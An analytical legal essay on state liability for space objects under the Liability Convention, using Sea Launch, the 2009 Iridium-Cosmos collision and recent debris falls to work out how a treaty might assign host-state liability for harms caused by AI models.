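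| NPO Yuzhnoye | Supplied the first two stages (15%) | Ukraine | Uncertain |
| Sea Launch Co. | Joint company registered in the Cayman Islands | United Kingdom | Possible launching state |
| Platform and command ship | The launch facility | Liberia, if they flew its flag | Launching state |

Both vessels sailed under the Liberian flag. Kerrest considered whether the home port in California might also count as a facility, which would have tied the launch to US territory. He found this hard to support because the rocket did not leave from there.

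The Emirates would also count as a launching state if its operator procured the launch. But satellite manufacturers placed Sea Launch's early orders, and the American company Hughes, which built Thuraya-1, had ordered ten launches by 1997. If Hughes bought the Thuraya-1 launch, the United States arguably procured it.

The flight had at least two likely launching states and up to seven possible ones. This seems to protect victims generously, but the protection depends on the rule that a company's launch counts as a launch by its state of nationality. Pedrazzi notes that some authors reject this rule and conclude that the Convention does not cover private launches from the high seas.

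Kerrest was more worried about the next company to launch at sea. He called the launch territory a "lock" in the system, because only technically and economically powerful countries had launch sites, and those countries could pay. A company can choose where to register itself and its ships much more freely than it can choose a launch site, so one launching at sea might pick states with weak rules and little money, as shipowners do.

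Sea Launch remained under American control, partly because of a trade agreement. The United States limited sales of cheap Ukrainian launches but made an exception for ventures that an American company led and the US government licensed. American law also requires a licence for launches abroad by foreign companies that Americans control. Kerrest regards such far-reaching licensing laws as a useful side effect of liability, since governments don't want to pay for damage from launches they had no power to stop.

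### Registration and satellites sold in orbit

The 1975 Registration Convention uses the same definition of a launching state and requires one of the launching states to register each object. The state of registry keeps jurisdiction and control over the object in space. Pedrazzi describes registration as a way of channelling responsibility and liability onto a single state, though the other launching states remain liable. In practice, registration mainly helps a victim identify a state to claim from, but states have not registered every object.

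When a satellite is sold, the state that registers it may not be one of the states liable for it. Launching-state status depends on what happened at the launch, so a later sale does not remove it. Perry (2025) points out in *To Boldly Go Where No Law Has Gone Before* that the original launching states remain liable for what a new owner does. The buyer's state is not liable under the Convention if it had no part in the launch, even though it may be the only government able to give the new owner orders. It may still be responsible under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, but that requires a breach of an obligation.

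States have not treated sales of satellites in orbit consistently. The United Kingdom registered the satellite BSB-1A after its launch from the United States in 1989. A Swedish company bought it in orbit in 1996, and Sweden then entered it on its own register as Sirius 1. Only a launching state can be a state of registry, so Sweden apparently considered itself a launching state, although Schrogl and Davies know of no Swedish involvement in the launch. By contrast, the Netherlands told the UN in 2003 that it was not a launching state for satellites that a Dutch company had acquired in orbit.

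Schrogl and Davies suggest an argument for Sweden's approach, that a buyer's state benefits from the launch and so could count as having procured it. This would put liability on a state with control, but it stretches "procure" a long way to apply it to a launch that took place seven years before the purchase.

The UN working group discussed these problems from 2000 to 2002. Its work led to General Assembly resolution 59/115, the UN General Assembly's *Application of the concept of the "launching State"* (2005), adopted in December 2004. The resolution recommends that states:

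- consider passing laws to authorise and supervise private space activities;
- consider agreements on joint launches;
- report voluntarily on how they handle sales in orbit, and consider harmonising their practices.

The resolution also states that it is not an authoritative interpretation of either convention. Schrogl and Davies explain that the United States would not accept an agenda item that could lead to an official interpretation or amendment. It therefore does not settle whether Japan procured the launch of QPS-SAR-12 or whether Sweden became liable for Sirius 1.

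### Wedenig's argument about software made for space

None of the launching-state tests depends on who wrote the software. Stefan-Michael Wedenig, a space lawyer at McGill University, argues in the university's *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space* that the software developer's state is responsible for AI made for use in space. He bases this on the phrase "national activities in outer space" in Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty.

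He argues first that work done on Earth can count as an activity in outer space if it is primarily and intentionally directed there, and that writing an AI system specifically to steer a satellite meets that test. He then argues that the activity is "national" to the state where the developer works, because that state has jurisdiction over the developer and is the only one able to authorise and supervise the activity. Wedenig and Nelson are more cautious in their 2024 conference abstract, *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space*. They say that Article VI is open-textured enough to "potentially" cover the developer's state, and that this state is "generally" best placed to supervise.

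The cautious version is better because the state that licenses a satellite can also control its software, by refusing a licence until the operator shows that the software is safe. The first part of the argument would also apply to much more than AI. A factory that makes valves only for spacecraft directs its work towards space just as intentionally, but few governments would accept responsibility for every valve. Wedenig needs a reason to treat software differently, and one possibility is that software makes decisions during the flight.

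Even if Wedenig is right, the developer's state does not become a launching state. Suppose a company in India writes the navigation system for a French satellite, launched from French territory, and the system steers it into a town in Peru. Peru can claim against France under the Convention without showing fault, but to claim against India it would have to rely on Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty and identify an obligation that India had breached. In a later book chapter, *The Liability of the Launching State Under the Outer Space Treaty* (2025), Wedenig concludes that the liability treaties are not entirely suitable for AI in all cases.

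Wedenig's argument hardly applies to general-purpose models. A company that trains one model to write emails, program computers and answer medical questions isn't directing its work primarily towards space, even if a satellite operator later uses the model. If another company adapts the model for spacecraft, Wedenig's reasoning leads to that company's state. He also limits the article to narrow AI, meaning systems built to solve similar problems.

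The policy argument for placing liability on the government best able to supervise the developer does carry over to AI. It supports treating the developer's home state as the host state, but only while that government can still affect what the model does.

### Five possible tests for an AI host state

Suppose an American company trains a model in Norway and serves it to customers from data centres in Ireland. A state-owned fund in the United Arab Emirates paid for the training in exchange for an Arabic version. A user in Australia gets the model to attack hospital computers in Kenya, and patients die. Kenya seeks compensation under a treaty based on the Convention.

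A test based on the developer's seat would make the United States liable. Kenya could apply it easily, since the public usually knows which company made a model. If the seat meant only the place of registration, however, the company could avoid U.S. liability by registering elsewhere. Sea Launch, for example, was a Cayman Islands company that Boeing managed from the United States. The treaty would have to take account of who actually controls the company, as American launch law does. The company could still move its managers and researchers abroad, but this would be slow and expensive, and many would refuse to go. The treaty should also fix the seat on the day of release, so that a company could not change the liable state by moving after an accident. The United States would then remain liable even after the company published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior and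 allow anyone who has them to run or modify it.

If the test were **the place of training**, Norway would be liable. The place of training is the closest equivalent to launch territory, and training, like a launch, is a fixed event that later copying does not change. Training a frontier model also takes a very large data centre, which only some countries have. But this test would tie a company to one country less firmly than Kerrest's does. The company could rent computers in Sweden for its next model, or do the first stage of training in Norway and the rest elsewhere, which would give the model several places of training. Norway might also know very little about what it was liable for. New Zealand requires a permit for each satellite, while the owner of a data centre may not know what its tenant is training. A treaty that used this test would push Norway to find out what was being trained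 in its data centres.

Modification is a bigger problem for this test. If someone in Vietnam retrains the published model on a few rented machines, Vietnam becomes a place of training too. The treaty would need a rule for whether Vietnam replaces Norway as the host state or becomes a second one.

If the host state is the one from which the company serves the model, Ireland would be liable, but probably not for long, because a company can move its traffic to another country far more easily than its staff or a training run. Kenya would also need the company's logs to learn which data centre had answered the user in Australia. The test gives strange results when the weights are downloaded. The attacker could run the model on a laptop in Australia, or on a hacked computer in Kenya, which would make Kenya the host state for its own losses. The state with the servers may be well placed to cut off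 an attack in progress, which is a good reason to give it a duty to help, but not to make it pay for everything.

**The state that bought or commissioned the model.** Whether the Emirates would be liable depends on the same disagreement as in space law. Its fund paid for the training and benefited from it, which fits the English word "procure", but did not organise the training, as the Russian word requires. A government that merely buys subscriptions for its civil servants should not count under either word, because it is more like a customer for satellite pictures than a customer for a launch. Companies could avoid this test by taking the same money as an ordinary investment, without promising an Arabic version. Many models would have no state buyer at all, so the test could only supplement another one. Publishing the weights would not change who had commissioned the original, but a state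 that commissioned the Arabic version could reasonably object to paying for an attack that used a different version.

The host state could be the state that authorised the model's release. If American and Australian regulators had both approved the model, both states would be liable, but if neither country required approval, no state would be. This rewards governments for not regulating, and companies could release their models first in countries that didn't require approval. With launch licences, Kerrest's account suggests that liability came first, and that states then required licences to protect themselves. The United States, which already exerts some control over AI releases, would have a reason to give up that control if liability depended on authorisation. The test makes the most sense for published weights, since approval is the last point at which a government can stop them from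 spreading. But someone who modifies the model later is unlikely to ask for a new approval.

The Convention uses all its tests, and an AI treaty could also use more than one. Using both the seat and the place of training seems most promising. The company would have to move both its management and its computers to escape a particular host state, and Kenya could claim the whole loss from either the United States or Norway. Adding the other three tests would make host states of countries with less control, and each release would need more licences and insurance.

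Norway would have good reason to object, because it would risk paying for a disaster in return for some electricity sales and data-centre jobs. It might refuse to host training unless the United States promised to cover Norway's share. The United States could then ask for a say in what Norway allowed. Neither agreement would reduce what Kenya could collect.

### Published weights and modified models

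When a company publishes a model's weights, its host state is in much the same position as a launching state whose satellite has been sold in orbit. Both remain liable for something other people now control. A satellite, though, has one buyer, and the government can set conditions before the sale. Perry cites Austrian and Danish laws under which a transfer needs permission, and notes that the new owner may have to promise to repay the state for any claim. A developer can require a similar promise in its licence terms, but it can't collect from thousands of anonymous downloaders.

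The host state would therefore have to act before publication. It could require tests and insurance, or forbid publication. A cautious government facing unlimited liability would be tempted to forbid it, even for models that researchers and small companies could have used safely. Perry makes a similar criticism of the Convention, arguing that liability without control is unfair and deters too much.

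The treaty could end the original host state's liability when someone else modifies the model. It would need a threshold, because otherwise a friendly company abroad could make a trivial change and free the developer's state from liability. The threshold in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines for the EU's AI law would work badly for this purpose. Under those guidelines, as a rule of thumb, whoever modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that.

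A better rule would keep the original host state liable and add the modifier's state. If the retrained version from Vietnam attacked the Kenyan hospitals, Kenya could claim from the United States, Norway or Vietnam, and those three states could divide the cost according to what each company had done. If nobody could identify the modifier, which would probably happen often, the original host states would bear the whole cost. That is harsh, but a developer that publishes weights knows that strangers will modify them, and Kenya had no say in the decision to publish.

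Stolen weights are a harder case, because the developer did not choose to release them. Perry reads the Convention as holding a launching state liable even after someone else seizes control of its satellite. The same rule would make the United States and Norway pay if thieves copied the American company's model and used it against Kenya. Both governments would have a strong reason to check the company's security, but even good security might not stop another state's intelligence service. If the treaty identified host states only by the company's seat and the place of training, the thief's state would owe nothing unless the thief retrained the model there.

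## The 2009 satellite collision: fault in orbit, absolute liability on the ground

A launching state must pay for damage on the ground even if nobody was careless, but it must pay for damage in orbit only if there was fault. The 2009 collision, the first between two intact satellites, showed how little states had agreed about what fault means.

On 10 February 2009, the satellites Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 collided nearly 800 km above Siberia at 11.6 km per second. Iridium 33 was one of 66 working satellites in a telephone network run by the American company Iridium. Cosmos 2251 was a Russian military communications satellite that had stopped working in about 1995. By September 2010, American trackers had catalogued 1,875 fragments larger than 10 cm (Weeden 2010, *2009 Iridium-Cosmos Collision Fact Sheet*). Analysts expected more than half of Iridium 33's fragments to stay in orbit for at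 least a century.

### What each side knew

Of the two satellites, only Iridium 33 could be steered. About eight hours before the crash, it fired a thruster twice to raise its orbit by 8.3 metres and keep its place in formation, which put it on course to hit Cosmos 2251. This account comes from a 2023 paper by Ryan Shepperd, an Iridium engineer who was at work that day (Shepperd, in *Subsequent Assessment of the Collision between Iridium 33 and COSMOS 2251*).

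Soon after the crash, Weeden's *Billiards in space* rejected the idea that the Iridium satellite had moved into the Russian satellite's path while avoiding another object. That account and the report of an Iridium manoeuvre can both be right, since the manoeuvre was routine and not made to avoid anything.

Iridium knew its own plans but had only public tracking data for Cosmos 2251. That data could be wrong by a kilometre or two even before anyone used it to predict the satellite's future position. Forecasts from the public data, reproduced in CelesTrak's *Iridium 33/Cosmos 2251 Collision*, put the expected miss distance between 117 metres and 1.8 km. The US military had much better data on both satellites but did not publish it, and it did not know about Iridium's manoeuvre. It had sent Iridium daily warnings in 2007, but these stopped at some point before the collision because they were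 so numerous and inaccurate.

KeepTrack, a satellite-tracking website, writes that hours before the collision, the military's system produced a message about Cosmos 2251 with a predicted miss of 584 metres. This is probably a mistake, because Weeden reports that neither the American nor the Russian military was screening these two satellites, and the 584-metre figure also appears in accounts of the public data.

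In 2011, Iridium and the US military reanalysed the week before the crash using their combined data. Iridium now treats a collision risk above 1 in 10,000 as too high. With a cautious allowance for error, the risk calculated from the combined data exceeded this level three days before the crash, and on the day Iridium planned the manoeuvre it was about 3%. The military's data alone showed almost no risk until the last day. Shepperd concludes that the two organisations could have prevented the collision with the methods available in 2009 if they had shared their data.

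### Why nobody claimed

Neither government made a claim. Iridium had a spare satellite ready, and Russia had lost only a piece of junk.

A claim under the Convention also faced legal obstacles. Russia had launched Iridium 33 from Baikonur in Kazakhstan, which made it a launching state of both satellites. *Too-Close Encounters of the Third Party Kind* (von der Dunk, 2010) concludes that the Convention therefore did not apply to the collision. That seems too strong, because the Convention excludes damage to a launching state's own nationals, and Iridium is not Russian. But Article III covers damage to a space object "of one launching State" by an object of another, so the United States would have wanted to present Iridium 33 as its own. It had never registered the satellite with the UN, and it had good reason not to claim it after the crash, since doing so could have made it liable for damage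 caused by hundreds of fragments.

A claimant would also have had to prove fault.

### What a claimant must prove under Article III

A state whose satellite is hit has to show that another launching state's space object caused the damage and that the damage was due to fault. The objects that collided in 2009 were easy to identify, but a small fragment that hit a satellite would be much harder to identify. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Limits of Liability* (2026) puts the number of pieces larger than 1 cm at over 1.1 million, while surveillance networks track fewer than 37,000 objects. The Convention also sets no standard of proof. *The Limits of Liability* argues for the balance of probabilities, which would help a claimant with incomplete data but not a claimant with no data.

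Article III makes a state liable for its own fault and for the fault of "persons for whom it is responsible". *The Standard of Due Diligence in Operating a Space Object* (Aoki, 2012) explains that if a company carelessly wrecks a foreign satellite, its state must pay even if the state supervised the company well and would owe nothing under the ordinary duty of due diligence. Even a fault rule for AI developers, if it used the same wording, would therefore make a state liable for much more than it is today.

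### Three readings of fault

The drafters left the word undefined on purpose, because they feared that arguing over it would delay the treaty.

On the narrowest reading, fault means breaking a binding rule of international law, and few such rules applied to collisions in orbit in 2009. No treaty gave one satellite right of way over another or required an operator to remove a dead one. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty does require states to act with "due regard" for the interests of others. Aoki thinks this would have obliged Russia to warn the United States if Russia knew that Cosmos 2251 was on a dangerous course, but there is no good evidence that it knew.

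Von der Dunk starts from a legal dictionary and reasons that fault requires a choice. Iridium could have moved its satellite, but Russia could not move its defunct one, so Iridium would be at fault. He finds this absurd and adds a second condition, that the operator knew it needed to act. This clears Iridium but shifts attention to the US government, which had the best surveillance network, and he is not satisfied with that result either. His test focuses on the last hours before the crash, but any Russian choice that mattered came years earlier, when Russia designed the satellite and chose its orbit.

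Aoki's own reading is that fault means failing to take the care expected of a reasonable operator. Satellite operators are experts in a dangerous business, so the standard is higher than for an ordinary person, and a tribunal could look to professional guidelines even if they do not bind anyone. Aoki applies this to each party:

- **Russia** left a dead satellite in orbit, but it launched Cosmos 2251 in 1993 and lost control of it before the main guidelines on removing satellites existed.
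- **Iridium** had told its American regulator in about 2001 that it would consider a collision-warning capability if suitable information became available, and that it would use manoeuvres to reduce the risk. Aoki would find it negligent only if reliable data were available, the collision was foreseeable, and it was reasonable to expect a manoeuvre.
- **The US government** gave precise warnings only to crewed missions and intelligence satellites. It began warning other operators soon after the crash, which suggests that it could have done so before. Aoki thinks that there is too little evidence to call this negligent.

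According to Shepperd's later account, Iridium had moved its satellite twice on the morning of the collision for routine reasons. This weakens Aoki's suggestion that expecting a manoeuvre might have been unreasonable because moving the ageing satellite could have ended its working life. Foreseeability is now Iridium's only serious defence, and it depends on whether a careful operator would have pressed the military for better data.

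In "State liability for space object collisions" (*European Journal of International Law*, 2018), Joel Dennerley argues that the gap has to be filled and that general international law can supply the definition. Dennerley describes the Convention as the only fault-based liability regime in international law, so there is no similar treaty to borrow a definition from. But general international law has a long line of cases on due diligence, which would lead to something like Aoki's reading. That reading is the most workable of the three because a tribunal could apply it before states agree on traffic rules, but two honest tribunals could disagree about what a reasonable operator would have done.

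### Whether guidelines have given the word more content

In 2007 the UN space committee endorsed guidelines on limiting debris, and in 2019 it endorsed guidelines on the long-term sustainability of space activities. *Space Liability*, by Bratu, Makapela and colleagues, includes a proposal to use the 2019 guidelines to measure how much care a state took. If tribunals did this, operators would have a reason to follow the guidelines, which might in time become binding custom.

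So far they are not binding, and states have ignored them with few legal consequences. Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in a weapons test in 2021 and created a large cloud of debris. If a fragment from that test wrecked another country's satellite, fault would be easier to show than in 2009, because Russia acted deliberately and knew what would happen. The claimant would still have to trace the fragment to the test.

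Changes in practice have probably done more than the guidelines. By the end of 2009, the US military was screening almost 1,000 active satellites and warning their operators 72 hours ahead of close approaches. Iridium now sends the military its manoeuvre plans. Today, an operator in any country could hardly argue that a collision was unforeseeable if it had ignored such a warning.

States still disagree about how serious a warning must be before a careful operator moves its spacecraft. China told the UN in December 2021 that its space station had needed to avoid satellites of the American company SpaceX twice. The United States replied that neither approach had met its threshold for an emergency warning.

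### Why bystanders get more protection than operators

*Autonomizing Outer Space* (Li, 2025, UC Irvine Law Review) repeats two reasons that delegates gave in the 1960s for absolute liability on the ground: victims would find it very hard to prove negligence, and the launching states got the benefits. Li adds that the rule pushes launching states to take precautions. People under a flight path did not choose the risk and can do nothing about it.

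Unlike people on the ground, a satellite operator chose to enter a dangerous place. It can often insure its satellite or manoeuvre it, and that satellite endangers others. Aoki describes the owner of a damaged satellite as someone who knew the risk, not as an innocent victim. If operators impose similar risks on one another, each gains about as much from the others' tolerance as it loses through its own, so it makes sense to shift a loss only when someone was at fault.

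This argument is weaker for debris. Cosmos 2251 endangered Iridium 33, but it was already defunct, so Russia had nothing to lose in a crash. A country with one satellite also imposes far less risk on a company with thousands than the company imposes on it. In *Fault Liability for Third Party Damage in Space*, Hertzfeld (2010) is most concerned about operators that had no part in a collision but are later hit by its fragments. He argues that a fault rule will rarely, if ever, compensate them, and wants strict liability for their losses, except those caused by debris already in orbit.

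Under the Convention, the standard of liability depends mainly on where the damage occurs. If a rocket stage falls on a rival launch company's factory, absolute liability protects the factory's owner, even though it is in the same business. If a fragment destroys a university's first small satellite, the university has to prove fault. The division is crude but easy to apply, because there is rarely doubt about whether something was on the ground or in orbit.

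### Article IV with numbers

Article IV deals with a collision that injures a third state. Suppose satellites belonging to states A and B collide, and debris falls on state C and causes $90 million in damage. A's operator is twice as much at fault as B's.

C does not have to prove any of this, because the damage is on the ground. It can collect the whole $90 million from A or from B, or part from each. A and B then divide the cost in proportion to their fault, so A ends up paying $60 million and B $30 million.

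| C collects | A and B then settle up | Final cost to A | Final cost to B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $90 million from A | B pays A $30 million | $60 million | $30 million |
| $90 million from B | A pays B $60 million | $60 million | $30 million |
| $45 million from each | A pays B $15 million | $60 million | $30 million |

If nobody can establish how much each side was at fault, A and B bear $45 million each. If C has already collected from B and A refuses to pay its share, B bears that loss and C is unaffected.

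Fault therefore still matters for damage on the ground, but the two states that have the evidence argue about it between themselves, after the victim has been paid or at least has an undisputed right to payment.

C would be much worse off if the debris had instead destroyed one of C's satellites, worth $90 million. C would then have to prove that A or B, or someone for whom one of them is responsible, was at fault in the first collision. Von der Dunk points out that C would need to trace the fragment only to the collision, not to a particular satellite. But if each party held half the relevant data, as in 2009, C might well recover nothing.

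### Li's reforms for satellites that decide for themselves

A satellite that chooses its own manoeuvres makes fault harder to prove, because its operator may have made no identifiable mistake. Chatzipanagiotis (2020), in *Whose Fault Is It?*, expects the unpredictability of machine learning to make such cases even harder. Li agrees and proposes three changes to the Convention.

The first would widen the definition of a launching state to include states that procure or control the AI running a space object. Li would also include private companies, so that a victim could claim directly from the firm that controlled the software.

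The second would weaken absolute liability on the ground. If an AI-controlled satellite fell on a town, the launching state would be absolutely liable only if it had not properly certified the AI for use in space. If it had properly certified the AI, the victim would have to show that the system operated below an accepted standard of care. Li would keep the present rule until states agree on how to certify such systems.

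Finally, Li would write standards of care into the fault rule, with stricter safety requirements for more autonomous systems, meaning those a human is less able to override. A tribunal would compare a system's design and behaviour with those standards, including how it handled conditions nobody had anticipated.

The proposals on launching states and standards of care would mostly help victims. Adding a defendant does not harm them if the original launching states remain liable. Fault in the 2009 collision was so hard to judge because there were no written standards of care, and the proposals would provide them.

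Changing the rule of absolute liability is a mistake. Li argues that it may be unfair to hold a state absolutely liable for decisions it did not control, but absolute liability never depended on control at the moment of the accident. The Soviet Union had lost control of Cosmos 954 months before it fell on Canada, and the rule still made sense because the Soviet Union, not Canada, had chosen to launch it. Ioana Bratu, Arno Lodder and Tina van der Linden, in an earlier article that Li quotes, see no particular difficulty in applying absolute liability to autonomous satellites.

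Li also argues that victims now have better access to information because companies publish more about their systems and accidents. The 2009 collision is evidence against this. The relevant facts were in a restricted military catalogue and one company's manoeuvre plans, and combining them took a special request two years later. A town hit by a certified satellite would need the training records and logs of its software, which are no easier to get.

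If certification were a defence for AI on Earth, absolute liability would become something close to a due diligence standard, and foreign victims would have had no say in the certification.

### Bystanders and participants in AI

An AI treaty could not sort victims by place, because AI has no equivalent of orbit, so it would have to sort them by how they came to be exposed to the risk. The reasons behind the Convention suggest treating someone as a participant if the loss came through a use of AI that they chose, had some control over, and expected to gain from, and as a bystander otherwise. The same person can be a participant for one loss and a bystander for another.

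A patient who dies because attackers used a foreign model to shut down a hospital is a bystander. Having benefited from medicines discovered with AI should not change that. Similarly, a Canadian trapper who listened to weather forecasts based on satellite data was still a bystander when Cosmos 954 came down.

A paying user whose AI agent deletes their files is a participant. They chose the product, could have kept a backup, and can rely on a contract and on consumer law. If a stranger uses the same model to empty that user's bank account, the user is a bystander, because their subscription had nothing to do with the loss. Payment is a poor way to tell participants from bystanders, since people who use a free version choose it just as freely.

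Users are still the hardest group to classify. They can't inspect the model, and a warning that it may make mistakes doesn't help them recognize one. A lonely teenager who is injured after following a chatbot's advice can only loosely be said to have chosen to use it. A treaty could treat children as bystanders, and adults too if the developer had concealed a known danger. For other users, a fault rule seems fair, particularly if it made the host state liable for the developer's carelessness, as Article III makes states liable for that of satellite operators.

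Firms that deploy a model are the clearest participants. A company that puts a model into its customer service or its factory does so for profit, and it can choose a different model, test the one it uses, and limit what that model is allowed to do. If the model damages the factory, the company should have to prove fault.

The company's status as a participant should not pass to the people it serves. If a hospital uses a model to calculate drug doses and a patient is poisoned, the hospital is a participant, but the patient is a bystander unless they had a real choice about the model's use. A small firm may not know it has deployed AI if an update added an AI feature to its accounting software. Until it finds out, it should count as a bystander, because it made no choice and had no chance to take precautions.

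If one developer's agent breaks into another's servers and corrupts a training run, both developers are participants who do the same dangerous work and expose each other to similar risks. But a developer whose office burns down after an AI-assisted attack on the local power grid is in the same position as the bakery next door and should have the same claim.

These distinctions would produce many more disputes than the Convention's line between ground and orbit. A rule could limit these disputes by presuming that every victim is a bystander unless the host state proves otherwise. The host state can often get the evidence from the developer, which knows who held an account and what it was used for. This would be harder with published weights, because the developer may have no record of who was using the model.

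Article IV would need less adaptation. Suppose two companies use AI agents to book cargo space at a port, and one agent runs on an American model and the other on a Chinese one. The agents interact in a way neither developer foresaw and switch off the refrigeration for other people's food, which rots. The owners of the food are bystanders, so their government could collect the whole loss from either the United States or China. The two host states would then have to work out which model was more to blame, using logs that each developer would probably rather keep from the other.

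## Debris that fell from orbit and led to no claim

Parts of rockets, satellites and space stations have fallen on land many times since Cosmos 954, but McGill University and *From orbit to courtroom*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing, both treat Canada's claim as the only one a state has made.

Debris is falling from orbit more often. The US Space Force issued nearly 820 re-entry warnings in 2025, up from 110 ten years earlier, according to Asahi Shimbun GLOBE+'s *頭上から落ちてくる巨大な「宇宙ごみ」 激化する開発競争が招く野放しの危機* (2026), the Japanese edition of a New York Times report by Selam Gebrekidan. An object weighing a tonne or more now re-enters the atmosphere about once a week, though most burn up or land in the sea.

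The table lists seven falls that could have led to a claim. "None known" means there is no clear public record of a payment, though the parties may have settled privately.

| Date | Place | Object | Launching state | Reported damage | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 1979 | Western Australia | Skylab space station | United States | Almost none | None known |
| May 2020 | Côte d'Ivoire | Long March 5B stage (probable) | China | Some buildings | None known |
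| March 2024 | Naples, Florida | Battery mount from the space station | United States, probably Japan | Holes in a roof and floors | None known |
| December 2024 | Mukuku, Kenya | Ring from a French rocket | France, possibly others | Cracks in buildings | None known |
| January 2025 | Turks and Caicos Islands | Starship upper stage | United States | One car | None known |
| February 2025 | Near Poznań, Poland | Falcon 9 upper stage | United States | Slight | None known |
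| May 2025 | Tamaulipas, Mexico | Starship booster | United States | Debris on beaches | None known |

### Skylab and the Long March 5B

Skylab, the first American space station, came down in July 1979. It weighed about 77 tonnes, and large pieces landed on farms and scrub around Esperance in Western Australia without hurting anyone. Australia had joined the Convention in January 1975, according to Verdragenbank, and could have claimed under it, but had almost nothing to claim for. President Carter told the Australian prime minister that the State Department would offer any help the country needed. The local council fined NASA A$400 for littering, and an American radio presenter paid the fine in 2009 with listeners' donations.

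On 11 May 2020, the nearly 20-tonne core stage of a Chinese Long March 5B rocket fell out of orbit near the coast of West Africa, six days after launch. People in Côte d'Ivoire then found pieces of metal, including a pipe about 12 metres long, and reported damage to buildings. The place and time matched the rocket's path, though no public investigation seems to have settled where the metal came from. Côte d'Ivoire also seems never to have joined the Convention, which would have left it without the treaty's claims procedure.

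### A house in Florida

On 8 March 2024, a metal post weighing 1.6 pounds went through the roof and upper floor of a family's house in Naples, Florida, while the owner's son was in a nearby room. It came from a pallet of old batteries that NASA had released from the International Space Station three years earlier, expecting all of it to burn up (Brown, 2026, *In 2024, a piece of a 5,800-pound battery pallet*). The post, made of a heat-resistant nickel alloy, survived.

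The Convention does not cover damage to a launching state's own nationals, so the owners, the Otero family, had to rely on American law. Their lawyer asked NASA for more than $80,000 and argued that Americans should get no less than a foreign victim would.

American law is much less generous, as Perry explains. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows people to sue the federal government only if its employees were negligent or acted wrongfully, and it bars claims over decisions the law left to officials' discretion. NASA could argue that its models had predicted the pallet's complete destruction and that releasing it was a discretionary decision. Another statute lets NASA pay claims even when it is not legally liable, but normally only up to $25,000. If NASA thinks a larger claim deserves payment, it has to report the claim to Congress.

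Japan was probably a launching state too, because the pallet had reached the station on a Japanese cargo ship launched from Japan. In theory, the United States might have tried to claim against Japan on the Oteros' behalf, but it would have been asking a partner to pay for damage done by equipment that NASA owned and had thrown away.

### The ring in Mukuku

On 30 December 2024, a metal ring about 2.5 metres across and weighing some 500 kg crashed into Mukuku, a village in southern Kenya, according to CBS News' *Space debris weighing over 1,000 pounds reportedly crashes into village in Kenya*. Capital FM reports that the ring took about two hours to cool and that villagers lit a fire and guarded it overnight because they were afraid someone would steal it. Some residents later reported cracks in nearby buildings.

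The Kenya Space Agency's *OFFICIAL STATEMENT MUKUKUVILLAGE* said the object was probably a separation ring from a rocket and promised to handle the matter under international space law. To do that, Kenya first had to find out whose rocket it was.

A Kenyan newspaper reported within days that the government had demanded compensation from India. The space agency called the report false and ruled out any link to an Indian mission, according to Xataka On's *A Half-Ton Metal Ring Fell From the Sky in Kenya*. But the head of a French company that tracks debris told reporters that the ring might have come from an Indian rocket, according to SpaceWar.

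The astronomer Jonathan McDowell considered seven possible sources for the ring in *The possible reentry in Kenya on 2024 Dec 30*. He rejected an Indian launch of the same day because it was four and a half hours after the ring fell. He thought the most likely source was an adapter from an Ariane 5 rocket launched in July 2008. But the entire adapter weighed 440 kg, less than the reported weight of the ring, and McDowell was not fully convinced that the ring came from space.

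Kenyan officials needed months to confirm that the object came from a French rocket that had launched an American broadcasting satellite. The French space agency said the object had been in orbit for more than 16 years, which fits McDowell's best candidate. France could hardly have denied being a launching state. According to a French parliamentary document, France is the launching state for every launch from its space centre in French Guiana and has agreed to bear a large part of the cost of damage to third parties.

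It is unclear whether Kenya has asked France for compensation. If it has, the request may not be a formal claim under the Convention, but it would be the closest thing to a second one.

### Falcon 9 and Starship

On 19 February 2025, the upper stage of a Falcon 9 broke up over Poland. SpaceX had launched it from California on 1 February and failed to bring it down over the ocean as planned. Pressure tanks landed around Poznań, one near a busy shopping centre. They hurt nobody and did very little damage. The argument in Poland afterwards was mostly about whether the Polish Space Agency had properly passed on a warning.

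SpaceX's much larger Starship has come down on the territory of two other countries after failing in flight. Neither flight described below was meant to complete an orbit, but the Convention covers attempted launches and flights into space more generally.

A Starship upper stage exploded on 16 January 2025, and pieces landed on the Turks and Caicos Islands, a British territory. The US Federal Aviation Administration received one report of damage, to a car. Another Starship failed over the region in March. In May the British government asked the United States to consider changing the flight path or timing of launches to protect British territories. The Convention has no procedure for requests to reduce future accidents.

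Mexico came closer to making a claim. A Starship booster broke up over the Gulf of Mexico on 27 May 2025, and debris turned up on beaches in the state of Tamaulipas. Another Starship exploded on a test stand in Texas on 18 June. A week later, President Claudia Sheinbaum said there was contamination and that her government was reviewing which international laws it could use to bring a case. SpaceX replied that the debris was not hazardous and that it had asked Mexico for help in recovering it.

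The Convention would have applied to only part of Mexico's complaint. The June explosion happened during a ground test, which probably doesn't count as an attempted launch. Debris from the May flight is covered, but Mexico would have had to show that littered beaches count as damaged property. It could have relied on Canada's argument about contaminated land, but the danger was much easier to dispute because there was no reactor.

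### Falls in 2026

In January 2026 the upper stage of a Chinese Zhuque-3 rocket, weighing about 11 tonnes, passed over Europe on its last orbits. British authorities asked mobile phone companies to test the emergency alert system. The stage fell into the Indian or Pacific Ocean, so probably nobody had a claim for the cost of these precautions.

In July, six metal spheres turned up on an Australian coast. An expert said that specialists still do not fully understand how debris survives re-entry (David, 2026, *Metal spheres found in Australia show how little we still know*).

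On 14 October, someone reported a metal object in a Minnesota cornfield that was 11 feet wide, according to MPR News' *Chinese rocket could be source of debris found in Minnesota field* (2026). Five days later, people found fragments in an oil palm plantation on the Indonesian part of Borneo. David's *China Rocket Debris* (2026) reports that the debris at both sites may come from Zhuque-2E rockets, which the private Chinese start-up LandSpace launches from the Jiuquan space centre.

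If that is right, China is a launching state for both, because both rockets launched from its territory. Investigators were still examining the debris in late October, and neither country had reason to hurry, because the one-year limit on claims would start when the launching state was identified.

### Why governments did not claim

States made no claims mainly because the losses were small. Nobody has died in any of these falls, and the only person recorded as being hit is a woman in Oklahoma, whose shoulder was brushed by a light piece of fibreglass in the 1990s. Canada's C$6 million claim took more than two years to produce a payment, and no foreign ministry would begin that process over damage to one car.

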